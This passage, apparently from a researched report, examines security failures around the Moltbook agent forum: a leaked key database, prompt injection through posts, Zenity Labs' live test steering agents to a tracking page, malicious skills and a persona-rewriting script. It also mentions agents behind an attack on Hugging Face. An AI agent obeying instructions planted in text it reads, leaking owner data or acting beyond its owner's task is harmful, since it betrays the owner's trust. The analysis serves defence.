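Moltbook had not set these rules. Using only the public key, Wiz requested a few agents' API keys, and the database returned them, including those of the site's most popular agents. If the rules had been in place, it would have returned an empty list or an error. Outsiders didn't need to know the tables' names, because a request for a table that didn't exist produced an error message that hinted at the names of real ones.

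Moltbook could also have limited the damage by storing only a hash of each key, a scrambled version that lets a site check a key without revealing it. NHIMG, a company that offers training in managing software credentials, recommends this practice. Anyone who copied the table would then have had no working keys, though without row-level security they could still have edited posts.

### O'Reilly's finding and 404 Media's check

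O'Reilly, the hacker who had tricked Grok into verifying his Moltbook account, found the open database independently of Wiz. 404 Media published his findings on 31 January in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*. He had contacted Schlicht about an earlier weakness, apparently the one he had used in the Grok trick, and offered to help. Schlicht answered that he was "just going to give everything to AI" and asked O'Reilly to send what he had. O'Reilly sent instructions for the AI, heard nothing for a day, and then found the open database, a much larger problem.

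404 Media's reporters confirmed for themselves that an outsider could take control of an agent. They found the database's address in the site's code, viewed the list of agents' keys and, with O'Reilly's permission, used what they had learned to update his Moltbook account.

It is unclear whose warning led Schlicht to act. Wiz's timeline begins with its own message to him, but Kirk (2026) writes in *Agents run amok* that at least two parties had notified Moltbook.

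### What the tables contained

| Type of record | Number | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' API keys | About 1.5 million | The ability to post as any agent |
| Owner records | More than 17,000 | Names and X handles, with some email addresses |
| Early sign-ups for a planned developer product | 29,631 | Further email addresses |
| Private conversations between agents | 4,060 | Messages, some containing keys for other services |
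| All records | About 4.75 million | Everything above, plus votes, comments and other data |

Reports gave different totals for the exposed email addresses. Wiz reported about 35,000. According to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026), the fault revealed the addresses of "more than 6,000 owners", which with the 29,631 sign-ups makes just over 35,000. Counting every owner record would give nearly 47,000, so most owner records probably had no email address. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* gives 30,000, which may be the sign-ups alone, rounded up.

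The total of 4.75 million records overstates the loss of privacy. In a podcast by the law firm Paul, Weiss, John Carlin says the records included votes and comments, and anyone could already read the comments on the site. The number of agents' keys is also a poor guide to how many people the leak affected, since Wiz's Gal Nagli had registered about a third of the agents himself.

The same caution applies to O'Reilly's warning in Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*. Each agent's record contained the codes for claiming it, so an attacker could have taken over any of the 1.47 million accounts without a verified owner. But most of those accounts probably had no owner waiting to claim them.

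The private conversations were few but included some of the most sensitive material. Agents had sent one another OpenAI keys in plain text, which a stranger could have used to run models at someone else's expense. Replacing the Moltbook keys would not have cancelled the OpenAI keys. Separately from the database fault, Brach and colleagues found API keys, passwords and seed phrases (the lists of words that restore a cryptocurrency wallet) in material that agents had posted publicly.

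### Three hours of repairs

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts Schlicht on X |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports that the table of agents is open |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that outsiders can still edit every post |
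| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks the editing |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, including the 29,631 sign-ups |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures the remaining tables |

Moltbook secured the tables in batches, so the early repairs stopped outsiders from reading agents' keys but not from rewriting posts. To show this, Wiz replaced the title and text of an existing post with a "responsible disclosure test" note. The next repair prevented Nagli from restoring the original, and Moltbook deleted the post a few hours later. This test altered the live site, although Wiz describes its review as "non-intrusive".

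The later of Li's two dates for the start of the shutdown also fits the timeline better, since Wiz was still editing a live post almost seven hours after the earlier date.

Securing the tables did not cancel keys that someone had already copied. O'Reilly told Gizmodo on 2 February that he assumed the old keys still worked, because replacing them would lock out every agent whose owner Moltbook could not contact. This was an obstacle if the site had email addresses for only about 6,000 of its 17,000 owners, although it also had their X handles.

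Moltbook apparently reset all the keys anyway. VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"* and Li both report this, though NHIMG found no source that confirmed it. If Li's date for the restart is right, a copied key may have worked whenever the site was online for up to two days after the database was secure.

### Why editing mattered more than reading

A leaked API key mostly harms its owner, who can replace it, but an edited post can affect every agent that reads it, because a language model may obey instructions hidden in the text (prompt injection). Someone with a stolen key could publish new posts under an agent's name, but those posts would start with no votes, whereas someone who could edit the database could rewrite a post already at the top of the site without changing its author, score or position, and neither people nor agents would have had an obvious way to notice.

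O'Reilly also described how an attacker with an agent's stolen key could post instructions from its account, which the agent might later follow because it seemed to have written them itself. This could work, but the January checklist didn't tell agents to go back to their own posts, so many would never have read the instructions.

Anyone could publish a hostile post from an ordinary account, but the database fault would have given an attacker a much larger audience and the names of agents that others already recognised. Kirk nonetheless considers the fault a side issue compared with the access owners had given their agents, such as control of calendars and home heating. How much harm an edited post could cause does depend on what the agents reading it can do.

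The worst case would have been an attacker gaining control of Moltbook's instruction files, which agents downloaded and followed. Wiz did not report that the fault extended to those files.

### What outsiders are known to have done

Only three kinds of use of the fault are well documented. Researchers and reporters read the exposed tables, 404 Media changed O'Reilly's account with his permission, and Wiz rewrote one post. NHIMG writes in its later review that nobody has publicly identified a malicious attacker, and that no source it examined confirms whether anyone else downloaded the database in bulk.

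According to NHIMG, TechCrunch reported in March that people had used exposed keys to impersonate agents and had written some alarming viral posts this way. The report quotes Ian Ahl of the security firm Permiso, who said that "you could grab any token you wanted and pretend to be another agent". In that quote, Ahl describes what people could do but doesn't identify a post that someone made with a stolen key.

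Registering a new account was so easy that there was little reason to steal one, except to post under a famous name. O'Reilly told 404 Media that the exposed keys included the one for Andrej Karpathy's agent, and suggested that a thief could use it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. The key would not have given access to Karpathy's X account, which had 1.9 million followers, but a screenshot of the agent's post could have spread on X. There is no sign that this happened.

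The lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that none happened. Someone who copied the keys would have left traces only in the server's logs, which outsiders can't see, and a post made with a stolen key looks like any other.

### Posts and votes from the exposed days

Wiz writes that the fault raises questions about the integrity of all posts, votes and karma scores from the period. The effect on research depends on the dates a study covers. Holtz's sample ends on the morning of 31 January, before the repair, and nearly all of the 44,376 posts that Jiang and colleagues labelled also predate it. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) uses data up to 29 March, when Moltbook reported 2,364,747 posts. The posts Jiang and colleagues labelled would be about 2% of that total.

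Even in the early samples, a few altered posts would hardly change an average over tens of thousands of posts, so results about reply depth or the share of greetings are fairly reliable unless someone tampered with the database on a large scale. Claims about individual posts are less reliable. Li used individual early posts to trace the origins of viral themes, but doesn't list altered posts among the study's limitations.

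Scores are the least trustworthy data, since one false number can distort a whole ranking. Moltbook could probably tell whether someone had directly edited the enormous totals of Shellraiser and KingMolt if it compared each total with the individual votes in its database. A post with 300,000 upvotes but only a few hundred recorded votes would point to direct editing.

Researchers could check some of the text themselves by comparing copies of the same early posts, which several teams downloaded at different times. If a post in Holtz's collection has different wording in a later collection, someone changed it in between. This method would miss edits made before the first copy and new posts made with stolen keys.

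### How far AI-written code explains the fault

Schlicht said that he hadn't written any of Moltbook's code and that "AI made it a reality". In *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026), Nagli linked this directly to the open database, calling the site "completely vibe-coded with zero human touch" and saying that Schlicht had done no security work on the database. Wiz argues more generally that AI coding tools don't yet reason about access controls for developers.

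This probably explains why the rules were missing, but not why nobody noticed. Trying the public key from outside would have exposed the problem. Wiz did so within minutes, and Schlicht could have asked an AI to run the same test. He was responsible for the decision to launch without any such check, regardless of who wrote the code.

O'Reilly told 404 Media that experienced developers make the same mistakes, and that badly configured logins are "as old as the web itself". Wiz's examples of similar faults include a data leak at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that employs professional engineers. O'Reilly thought the newer problem was that people could build complicated systems without understanding them. Many choose Supabase because they can manage it by clicking through menus instead of typing database commands. He said two such commands would have protected Moltbook's keys.

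The same fault had already appeared in apps built with Lovable, a service that makes apps from a user's description. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) describes missing or inadequate row-level security in those apps up to April 2025. According to an X post it reproduces, a researcher scanned 1,645 of them and found 170 (about 10%) with databases anyone could read. Ganglani (2026), in *Lovable AI Data Leak*, reports a scan from this November that found about 4,000 of 159,041 apps (2.5%) leaking data.

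The two scans may have used different tests, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the apps became safer. The scans suggest that the fault is common but that most AI-built apps don't have it. Neither figure has a comparable one for hand-written sites, so they can't show whether AI makes the fault more likely. Better models haven't ended such problems. In November, The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) reported 35,578 apps that anyone could open without signing in, a related but different fault.

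Lovable disputes the 2025 entry, saying its customers accept responsibility for protecting their apps' data. That is a lot to ask of customers who can't read the code, because a site without row-level security works normally and shows its owner no sign of a problem. Wiz suggests that AI tools should turn on row-level security by default. A developer who then forgot to write the access rules would probably see a page with its posts missing, and would notice before anyone else did.

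## How posts could attack the agents that read them

Even with the database closed, a stranger could attack agents by prompt injection, putting instructions in a post for the model to follow. Attempts were common on Moltbook from the first days, but successful attacks are much harder to find.

### Why a model can't reliably tell data from commands

Most software keeps commands separate from the material it works on. If someone types "delete everything" into a search box, the search engine looks for pages containing those words. A language model receives the owner's request, the persona file and a stranger's post as one sequence of text, without that separation, and predicts what should come next. Kirk writes that language models "dissolve the traditional boundaries between data and commands".

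Developers mark where each part of the input begins and train models to prioritize the owner's words over text from a web page. But the model learns this as a tendency, and no separate program enforces it. A model also can't ignore every instruction in a document, because owners often want it to follow one. For example, an agent joined Moltbook by downloading a file from a website and following the instructions in it, which is also how many attacks work.

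Suppose a post offers a tip about keeping notes and ends with a request that any agent reading it use the word "marmalade" in its next comment. At its next heartbeat, an agent fetches the newest posts, and OpenClaw adds them to the model's input. The model might comment on the tip and ignore the request, or it might include "marmalade". Either way, OpenClaw sends the comment to Moltbook with the agent's API key. It has no way to check whether the word came from the owner or a stranger. If the agent also saves the request in MEMORY.md, the word could turn up in its comments for weeks.

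If the post instead asks for the owner's time zone, which is in USER.md, the agent follows the same steps, but its comment publishes private information.

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, which lets an attacker steal data through an agent. Moltbook's feed contained untrusted text, and agents could send data out by posting comments. OpenClaw agents also had access to private data, since by default they read Moltbook in the same conversation they used for their owners' work. An agent with powerful tools can also do damage without revealing anything. One agent introduced itself on Moltbook as having access to its owner's calendar and smart home, and Kirk suggests that a hostile post might persuade it to turn up the heating.

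### 506 attempts in three days

*RISK ASSESSMENT REPORT Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) gives an early count of injection attempts. Riegler and Gautam, from the Simula institutes in Oslo, collected 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from 28 to 31 January. They found injection attempts in 506 posts (2.6%) and commands for Moltbook's API in 28 comments.

Most of the attempts described in detail were bids for popularity. An account called thehackerman published 60 nearly identical posts with a hidden passage asking agents to upvote the post and follow Hackerclaw, the account behind the flood of "No more humans" slogans. Another account, named after Adolf Hitler, wrote 17 of the 28 comments that contained commands. It asked for followers and told agents that any hesitation they felt was only their training. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact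 at scale*, Riegler says this behaviour "is not something the agents came up with on their own". 10a Labs point out that the same text is equally dangerous to the agent reading it whether a person or a model wrote it.

The 2.6% figure could be too high or too low, because Riegler and Gautam don't explain exactly what counted as an attempt. They recommend filtering for hidden tags, API addresses and typed commands. If they used similar patterns to count attempts, they would have included some harmless bug reports that quoted a command and missed attacks written in plain English. Their sample also included about 45% of the site's posts at the time but only 1.2% of its comments.

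Riegler and Gautam go well beyond their evidence when they call the manipulation techniques "effective", because they counted attackers' posts but did not measure how other agents responded. They also go too far in calling the 1.5 million registered accounts a "dormant botnet", since most of those accounts probably had no working agent behind them. They could have checked whether thehackerman's posts, which contained a hidden passage, received more upvotes than similar posts without one.

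BriefGlance's *AI's Shadow Network* (2026) gives a much higher figure from 10a Labs, with nearly one in five posts "toxic, manipulative, or malicious". This figure isn't comparable with the lower one because it includes insults and scams. Jiang and colleagues used the same three labels, and their shares add up to 18.5%, so the 10a Labs figure may be their estimate repeated, with Hackerclaw's flood included.

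### Did agents act on what they read?

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports the best test on the live site. The researchers first gave their own agents, running on GPT-5.2 and Claude models, a copy of Moltbook's feed with one altered post. The agents mostly ignored crude injections and skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam, but posts that read like ordinary contributions worked better. The researchers then published such posts on Moltbook with a link to a harmless page that recorded visits. In less than a week, the page received over 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries.

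Zenity Labs counts each IP address as one agent, which is doubtful. Search engines and researchers downloading Moltbook in bulk may also have followed the links, and two agents in one home usually share an address. The write-up refers to "over 1,000" agents in one place and "hundreds" in another. Agents also open links routinely, and many that opened this one might have refused a harmful request. But the visits show that strangers' posts could get agents to act outside Moltbook. Opening a link exposes an agent to more untrusted text, and the request for the page can itself carry data out.

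Moltbook's spam gave agents some accidental protection. So many advertisements arrived that a new post stayed among the newest for five to ten minutes at most. The site also suspended an account for repeating a post. Zenity Labs got around both obstacles by using several accounts, varying the wording and upvoting its own posts, and a real attacker could have done the same.

Whether an injection works depends heavily on the model the agent runs on. The Decoder reports a laboratory test in which OpenClaw running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 2 out of 100 for security, and 91% of injection attacks succeeded. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 it scored 39, which is still poor.

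An agent running a newer model did much better in a public challenge. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes inviting anyone to email an OpenClaw agent called Fiu and try to make it reveal a secret file. Over 2,000 people sent more than 6,000 emails, and none got the secret. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection, and had a short list of rules against obeying emails.

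If those emails had been independent attempts of equal quality, no successes in 6,000 would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. Even at that rate, a post that 10,000 agents read could fool five of them. But the emails weren't independent, because one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Fiu was also unusually alert, because it had warnings that a Moltbook agent reading a friendly thread would not have had. It noted in its memory that the volume of emails suggested a security exercise, and obvious attacks made it suspicious of the next emails until Irarrázaval started processing each one separately.

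### Could an injection spread by itself?

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that a single injection could spread through the whole network as one agent's output becomes another's input. Fortune reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus has a similar fear, which he calls "chatbot transmitted disease".

A hostile post can cascade only if it makes agents repeat it. If n agents read each copy and a share p of them publish a new one, each copy produces n × p more. With 100 readers and a 1% chance, each copy produces one more on average, so the number of new copies in each round stays level. It grows only if n × p is greater than 1. Zenity Labs saw other agents publish variations of its posts, which is the first step in a cascade, but it doesn't report how many did so or whether those copies produced more. Moltbook's rapid turnover would have kept n low for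 most posts, unless an attacker had used the open database to edit one that was already popular.

### Instructions and warnings among agents

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied how often agents told one another to do things and how others answered. They searched 39,026 posts for terms associated with instructions, such as "run", "must" and "how to", and scored each post by dividing the number of matches by its length. They classed the 7,173 posts (18.4%) that scored above zero as "action-inducing".

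The 18.4% figure would include suggestions to use a better filing system and advice to check a skill before installing it, so it doesn't measure risky instructions, despite the paper's subtitle. The example words also include "do" and "use", which would probably appear in far more than 18.4% of posts. Either many posts were very short or the actual word list was narrower than described.

Manik and Wang also sorted 5,712 comments by keyword. Most fell into a neutral group, and agreement was more common overall than warnings, which they identified from terms like "unsafe" and "risky". Warnings made up a larger share of the comments on action-inducing posts than of those on other posts, and they conclude that agents regulate one another. However, if a post advises agents to inspect skills and a comment agrees that unknown skills are "unsafe", their method counts the comment as a warning against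 the post. Security posts contain many instructions and attract many comments with security words, so such miscounting could explain some or all of the difference.

Real warnings would have helped only agents that read them in time. An agent could request a list of posts without their comments and act on a post before seeing any objections to it. Manik and Wang had no data on whether agents carried out any of the instructions.

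### Malicious skills

Skills give attackers a more direct route than posts do. If the agent or its owner runs a script that comes with a skill, the attacker's code runs on the owner's computer, and the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model of anything further. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenSourceMalware found 14 fake cryptocurrency trading tools on the skill directory ClawHub that infected computers to steal data or crypto wallets. One reached ClawHub's front page and got people to paste in a command that downloaded a harmful script.

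The security firm Koi Security then checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. One campaign accounted for 335 of them, so the figure reflects one very active attacker more than widespread dishonesty among skill authors. The count also doesn't show how many people installed the malicious skills. O'Reilly, the hacker who found the open database, showed that it was easy to get people to install a skill. He uploaded a harmless one that contacted his server and inflated its download count, and Kirk reports that many unsuspecting users then downloaded it.

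Malicious skills are the clearest case of real attacks involving OpenClaw, but they didn't depend on Moltbook. The forum could at most have helped advertise them through its hundreds of thousands of links to ClawHub.

### The Molt Church script

The sign-up script for Crustafarianism, Moltbook's lobster religion, shows how a post could lead to a lasting change in an agent. ClawHub's *Church of Molt* (2026), an automated review dated 10 May, found that the script sends the agent's name and a verse to the church's website and saves an API key for later contributions. The script also adds the church's identity and tenets to SOUL.md, creating the file if needed, and writes a second file in the agent's memory folder.

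A post is one of many texts from strangers in the model's input, and it soon drops out. Once a script has copied the text into the persona file, the model receives it on every turn, even when the agent is working on its owner's email. The text also appears where the owner's own description of the agent should be. An agent that read an invitation on Moltbook and ran the script would therefore remain a Crustafarian until someone edited the file.

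The script mostly does what the church advertises, so it isn't an attack in the usual sense. ClawHub warns about it because an owner might not have intended the change to last. A different version, ClawHub's *Crustafarianism*, never writes to the persona file, SOUL.md. It saves the tenets only if asked and tells agents to join only at their owner's explicit request. It claims more than 850 members, but there is no record of how many ran the version that changes the persona file, or whether their work for their owners changed afterwards. A hostile script could use the same method to add harmful instructions to an agent's persona file.

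### Instructions from Moltbook's own server

Attackers would have gained the most by controlling Moltbook's instruction files, which agents were told to follow on every visit. They wouldn't have needed to disguise an instruction or get it to the top of the feed. Willison hoped the site's owner would never turn on its users or "have their site compromised".

The fall in posts after the March rewrite suggests that these files could greatly influence what agents do. But agents didn't follow every change, so an attacker couldn't have counted on all of them obeying. A well-trained model would also probably refuse a plainly harmful order.

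Agents still depended on Moltbook's instructions after the first weeks. In an audit on 19 March, the security company Snyk rated the Moltbook skill a medium risk, partly because it had agents follow files that could change at any time. By then Meta was taking over the site, so owners who had trusted Schlicht with their agents' instructions now had to trust Meta.

### Passwords in public and the search for victims

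Brach and colleagues counted the secrets that agents had posted publicly by 7 February. In 2.66 million pieces of text, their software found 140 apparent passwords, 48 API keys and 7 wallet recovery phrases. It recognised passwords by the word "password" in front of them, API keys by a format that OpenAI uses, and recovery phrases by 12 or more consecutive words from a standard list.

The 195 matches may overstate or understate the number of leaks, because the software would flag an invented password in a tutorial but miss a key in another company's format. It also flagged 541 US social security numbers, which seems far too many and suggests that at least some of its patterns were unreliable. The study also doesn't show whether the keys worked or why agents posted them. An agent might have obeyed a hostile post, or it might have copied a settings file into a request for help.

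The only successes on record are the visits to Zenity Labs' page, the infections from fake skills and attacks in laboratories. Brach and colleagues mention "API-key exfiltration" in a short summary of earlier Moltbook studies, but give no example or victim. Riegler and Gautam, Zenity Labs and Kirk don't identify an owner who lost money or data because an agent obeyed a Moltbook post, and neither do Brach and colleagues. Some thefts may have gone unnoticed, since an owner would have had to read the agent's records to connect a missing key with a post. Still, with so many attempts and so many people looking for a scandal, large-scale theft through posts would probably have produced at least one well-documented victim.

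### What each defence leaves open

Because no one can yet guarantee that a model will ignore hostile text, most proposed defences limit what happens when it doesn't.

| Defence | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A separate computer or sandbox | Damage to the owner's other files | Misuse of accounts the agent can use |
| Narrow, short-lived access | What a stolen token opens, and for how long | Misuse of whatever the token allows |
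| Keeping passwords out of the model's input | The agent posting them | Misuse through tools; leaks of other private facts |
| The owner's approval for risky actions | Commands the owner would refuse | Approval without reading |
| Filters for known attack patterns | Crude, repeated injections | Attacks in ordinary language |
| A Moltbook agent with no private data | Leaks about the owner | Spam, running costs and attacks on other agents |

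Kirk recommends recording every action and using short-lived tokens, which a separate service would issue on behalf of a named person. This would greatly reduce the damage from a leaked key, but an agent with permission to read a calendar could still reveal its contents. Riegler and Gautam's proposed filters would have stopped thehackerman, but probably not the ordinary-looking posts that worked best for Zenity Labs.

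The measure in the last row of the table protects an owner most reliably, because an agent can't leak information it doesn't have. It also removes much of the reason to visit Moltbook, because the agents whose posts people found most interesting drew on their owners' projects and families. An agent without that material would have had little to contribute except generic opinions.

Willison thought the most promising approach was CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, though he had not seen a convincing implementation. In CaMeL, one model plans the steps using only the owner's request. Another model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses. A stranger's post could not add a step such as "send this file", but it could still influence the wording of a comment, because the agent visits Moltbook to respond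 to other agents' posts.

### What OpenClaw has changed

OpenClaw's developers first tried to make skills safer. They announced that the security service VirusTotal would scan everything on ClawHub, and the software now blocks any release that ClawHub has marked as malicious. Later, according to OpenClaw, each skill also got a scan for hidden instructions and a card showing what it does and where it came from. The scans still flag some safe skills and miss some malicious ones. In one month, about 460 appeals from authors concerned skills that the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported new malicious skills on 25 June, including two that stole data from Macs. Owners can also install skills from outside ClawHub.

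Other changes limit what an agent can do once something has gone wrong. OpenClaw describes a library that keeps file operations inside a chosen folder, a way to send network traffic through a filter the owner sets up, and approval requests that show commands hidden inside other commands. Its developers acknowledge that the file library doesn't restrict a plugin that is allowed to run any command, that some traffic can bypass the filter, and that users who get too many approval requests switch them off. The sandbox was still off by default in version 2.0.

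Steinberger writes on OpenClaw's blog that passwords and keys now reach tools by reference, so they don't end up in the model's input or the agent's logs. He also reports 1,309 security advisories between 10 January and 30 April, of which maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. In September, an outside audit by Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The developers have fixed the ones that needed action. These are mostly coding errors, and patching them can't make a model reliably distinguish a post from an order.

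Steinberger says OpenClaw is built for "one trusted person per agent", and that anyone who shares an agent with strangers gives them access to its tools. An agent sent to Moltbook read text from strangers on every visit, and any of them could try to give it orders, though its owner may have thought of it as still having one user.

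## How opinion moved between alarm and dismissal

Within ten days of Moltbook's launch, Elon Musk had connected it with the singularity and MIT Technology Review had called it "AI theater". Evidence against early claims about the site came out that week, but the best-known commentators changed their minds much less than the headlines suggest. Some had already praised the site and warned about it on the same day.

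### Friday 30 January

Guo's *When AI Agents Go Social* dates Karpathy's famous post to Friday 30 January. He wrote that agents were "self-organizing" on a site of their own and even discussing how to speak privately. In his phrase "takeoff-adjacent", "takeoff" means a rapid rise in the abilities of AI systems, usually because they have begun to improve themselves.

In those first days, people had little to go on except the posts, screenshots of them and the totals on the homepage. *36,000 AI Agents Are Now Speedrunning Civilization*, a post from that time, quotes Karpathy and says the site grew from one agent to more than 36,000 in 72 hours. It also lists titles such as "Can my human legally fire me for refusing unethical requests?" But the total counted registrations, most of which never led to a post, and the titles don't show whether an agent or a person chose the subject.

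The same Friday, Bill Lee, a board member at the cryptocurrency company BitGo, wrote "We're in the singularity", and Musk replied "Yeah". *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) reports that on Saturday Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity". The term usually means a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and control and keeps improving itself. Musk's post gave no evidence from the site, and its other sentence was about how little of the Sun's power people use.

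By then Karpathy had already published a much more cautious post. Ma dates it to late on the same Friday, before 404 Media reported the open database and before Musk's most quoted remark. Still, press accounts tend to describe the post as a retreat. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, writes that Karpathy "later backtracked", and Futurism counts him among the "hype men" who walked back their remarks as reality set in.

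In that second post, Karpathy called Moltbook a "dumpster fire" full of spam, scams and posts that people had prompted or faked for advertising money. He advised people not to run the software. He had tried it only in an isolated environment, and "even then I was scared" (Roytburg, 2026, *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*). He conceded that he might be overhyping what people could see that day, but said he was not overhyping large networks of agents in principle. He thought much of the disagreement was between people who looked at the current state of AI and people who looked at its rate of improvement.

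Willison also held both views from the start. In the blog post where he called Moltbook the most interesting place on the internet, he described much of its content as "the expected science fiction slop". He also found useful posts, such as one about controlling an Android phone. Three days later the New York Times quoted him making the same criticism: "Most of it is complete slop". Willison (2026) recalls that the reporter had planned to describe him as "intrigued" by the bots' science fiction talk. He suggested "entertained" instead, because he had seen the same thing in earlier projects. According to the article, he was more impressed by how much more powerful agents had become in a few months and by how much people wanted them.

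### From the open database to "AI theater"

Three pieces of bad news about Moltbook came out between Saturday 31 January and Monday 2 February. 404 Media reported that outsiders could take over any agent's account. Stewart investigated three viral screenshots about private communication and found that two were linked to people marketing messaging apps and the third showed a post that didn't exist. Wiz then reported that only 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents.

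These findings concerned the site's security, the origin of three screenshots and the size of its membership. None measured how many posts humans had written. Even so, Roytburg's article opens by calling Moltbook "mostly just a hall of mirrors", a judgment based mainly on Wiz's count of owners.

Alexander gave a more careful verdict that Monday in Astral Codex Ten. After a long tour of the site, he judged it "not too real yet", mainly because agents abandoned nearly everything they started. He also cited an early paper showing how shallow their discussions were. He expected this to change as models improved, and imagined a "95% fake AI swarm" (a figure of speech, since nobody had measured the percentage) gradually becoming less fake.

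On 3 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference in San Francisco that "Moltbook maybe (is a passing fad) but OpenClaw is not", according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman dismisses Moltbook as likely fad* (2026). He argued that AI becomes much more powerful when it can use a computer generally as well as write code. Altman had a commercial interest in this argument. He also promoted OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, and eleven days later Steinberger, who created the OpenClaw software, announced that he was joining OpenAI.

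MIT Technology Review's "AI theater" article, published on 6 February, reported that the post Karpathy had shared "was written by a human pretending to be a bot" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). The known evidence did not establish this. Stewart had linked such posts to people with something to sell, which gives a motive but doesn't show who wrote them. Eudaemon_0 had also publicly claimed to have written the post about encryption. The article also argued that even posts by bots were "more puppetry than autonomy", because people had set up and prompted the bots. The security expert Bruce Schneier recommended the article on his blog, Schneier on Security, in March.

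Some critics went further, including the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, which said that "Everything about Moltbook is hype". It pointed out that one person could register many agents and that people could pose as agents. Both points were true and gave good reason to distrust the membership figure, but neither ruled out a large number of real agents.

Meta's purchase on 10 March revived the argument but didn't settle it. TechCrunch described Moltbook in its headline as a network that "went viral because of fake posts", while lambpetros wrote in the essay that its agents had gone on strike. Before the deal, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had said that he didn't find the site particularly interesting and was more amused by people sneaking in and posing as bots. The purchase is therefore poor evidence that Meta believed in an agent society, especially as the company's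 stated interest was in the directory of agents.

### Agents organising themselves

Jack Clark of Anthropic made the best case for taking Moltbook seriously as an early agent society. In *Import AI 443*, Clark (2026) called it a "wright brothers demo". Earlier demonstrations had mostly involved tens or perhaps hundreds of agents, while Moltbook had tens of thousands. He also described it as a huge shared notepad that any agent could read and write on. Agents might use it to influence newcomers or coordinate on a large scale, and a developer might turn its best discussions into a training environment for future models.

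Clark phrased most of this as questions about the future, so the quality of the posts in February doesn't refute him. But the comparison with the Wright brothers is too generous, because their crude aircraft did fly. Moltbook demonstrated scale more than cooperation, since its many agents shared a notepad but rarely answered each other's comments.

Later events supported the forecast more than the example. The OpenAI agents behind July's attack on Hugging Face had used a message board, so a shared board can apparently help agents coordinate. But those agents were working on the same company's evaluation, while Moltbook's agents had thousands of owners and no common task.

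### Imitation and human performance

Sceptics had two explanations for the strange posts. The AI researcher Dhruv Batra, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick and Willison thought models were imitating text from their training. MIT Technology Review gave more weight to humans directing the agents.

Batra had worked on the 2017 Facebook experiment in which chatbots drifted away from English, and Kahn uses that experiment to explain why Moltbook was different. Facebook's bots were still in training, which reinforced whatever produced good deals, so an efficient shorthand could take hold. The models on Moltbook had already finished training and nothing on the site changed them, so activity there could not reinforce a secret language in the same way.

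A model could write about wanting to talk in private just by imitating science fiction or forum users who constantly ask to continue in private messages. Batra noted that the training data probably also included news coverage of his own experiment, which would make the posts "an echo of an echo of an echo". Once one agent had written about robot consciousness, agents that read the post were more likely to write about it too.

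This explains the subjects and style well. It also weakens the case for human authorship, because if models readily write such posts when they see a forum for AIs, nobody needs to have dictated them. Critics often gave both explanations together, as though each supported the other. Evidence that models tend to write about a subject doesn't show that a person told them to, although a post can have both causes.

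Kahn acknowledges a limit to the imitation argument. Agents trained heavily by trial and error, and made to cooperate, might develop private languages, as researchers have seen several times in small experiments. He didn't extend his scepticism about Moltbook in February 2026 to every future group of agents.

### A security warning whatever the agents meant

Gary Marcus warned about OpenClaw before Wiz published its findings, calling it "a weaponized aerosol". The security researcher Nathan Hamiel gave him the technical reason: "These systems are operating as 'you'". A phone or computer normally stops one program from reading another's data, but an agent acts with its owner's permissions across many programs, so those barriers don't stop it. In Platformer, Newton cites a warning from the security company Palo Alto Networks that an attacker could plant several harmless-looking pieces of text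 in an agent's memory over time, and that the agent might later combine them into a working instruction.

The security concerns don't depend on whether agents are conscious, sincere or even interesting, so people who disagreed about the agents themselves could share them. Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, still called Moltbook "one of the wildest experiments in AI history" in UnHerd. Batra, who dismissed the talk of conspiracy, called OpenClaw "a security nightmare" and would not put it on any device with personal data. He was building a competing assistant, but the security findings don't rely on his word.

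The predicted disaster hasn't arrived, but Willison's version of the warning allows for that. He named OpenClaw-style assistants as "most likely to result in a Challenger disaster", after the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. NASA had seen damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights and had come to accept it because the crews returned safely. Willison expected the assistants' owners to likewise take bigger and bigger risks as long as nothing went badly wrong. On this view, a year without a disaster is only weak reassurance, although the warning is also hard to disprove.

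### A rehearsal in public

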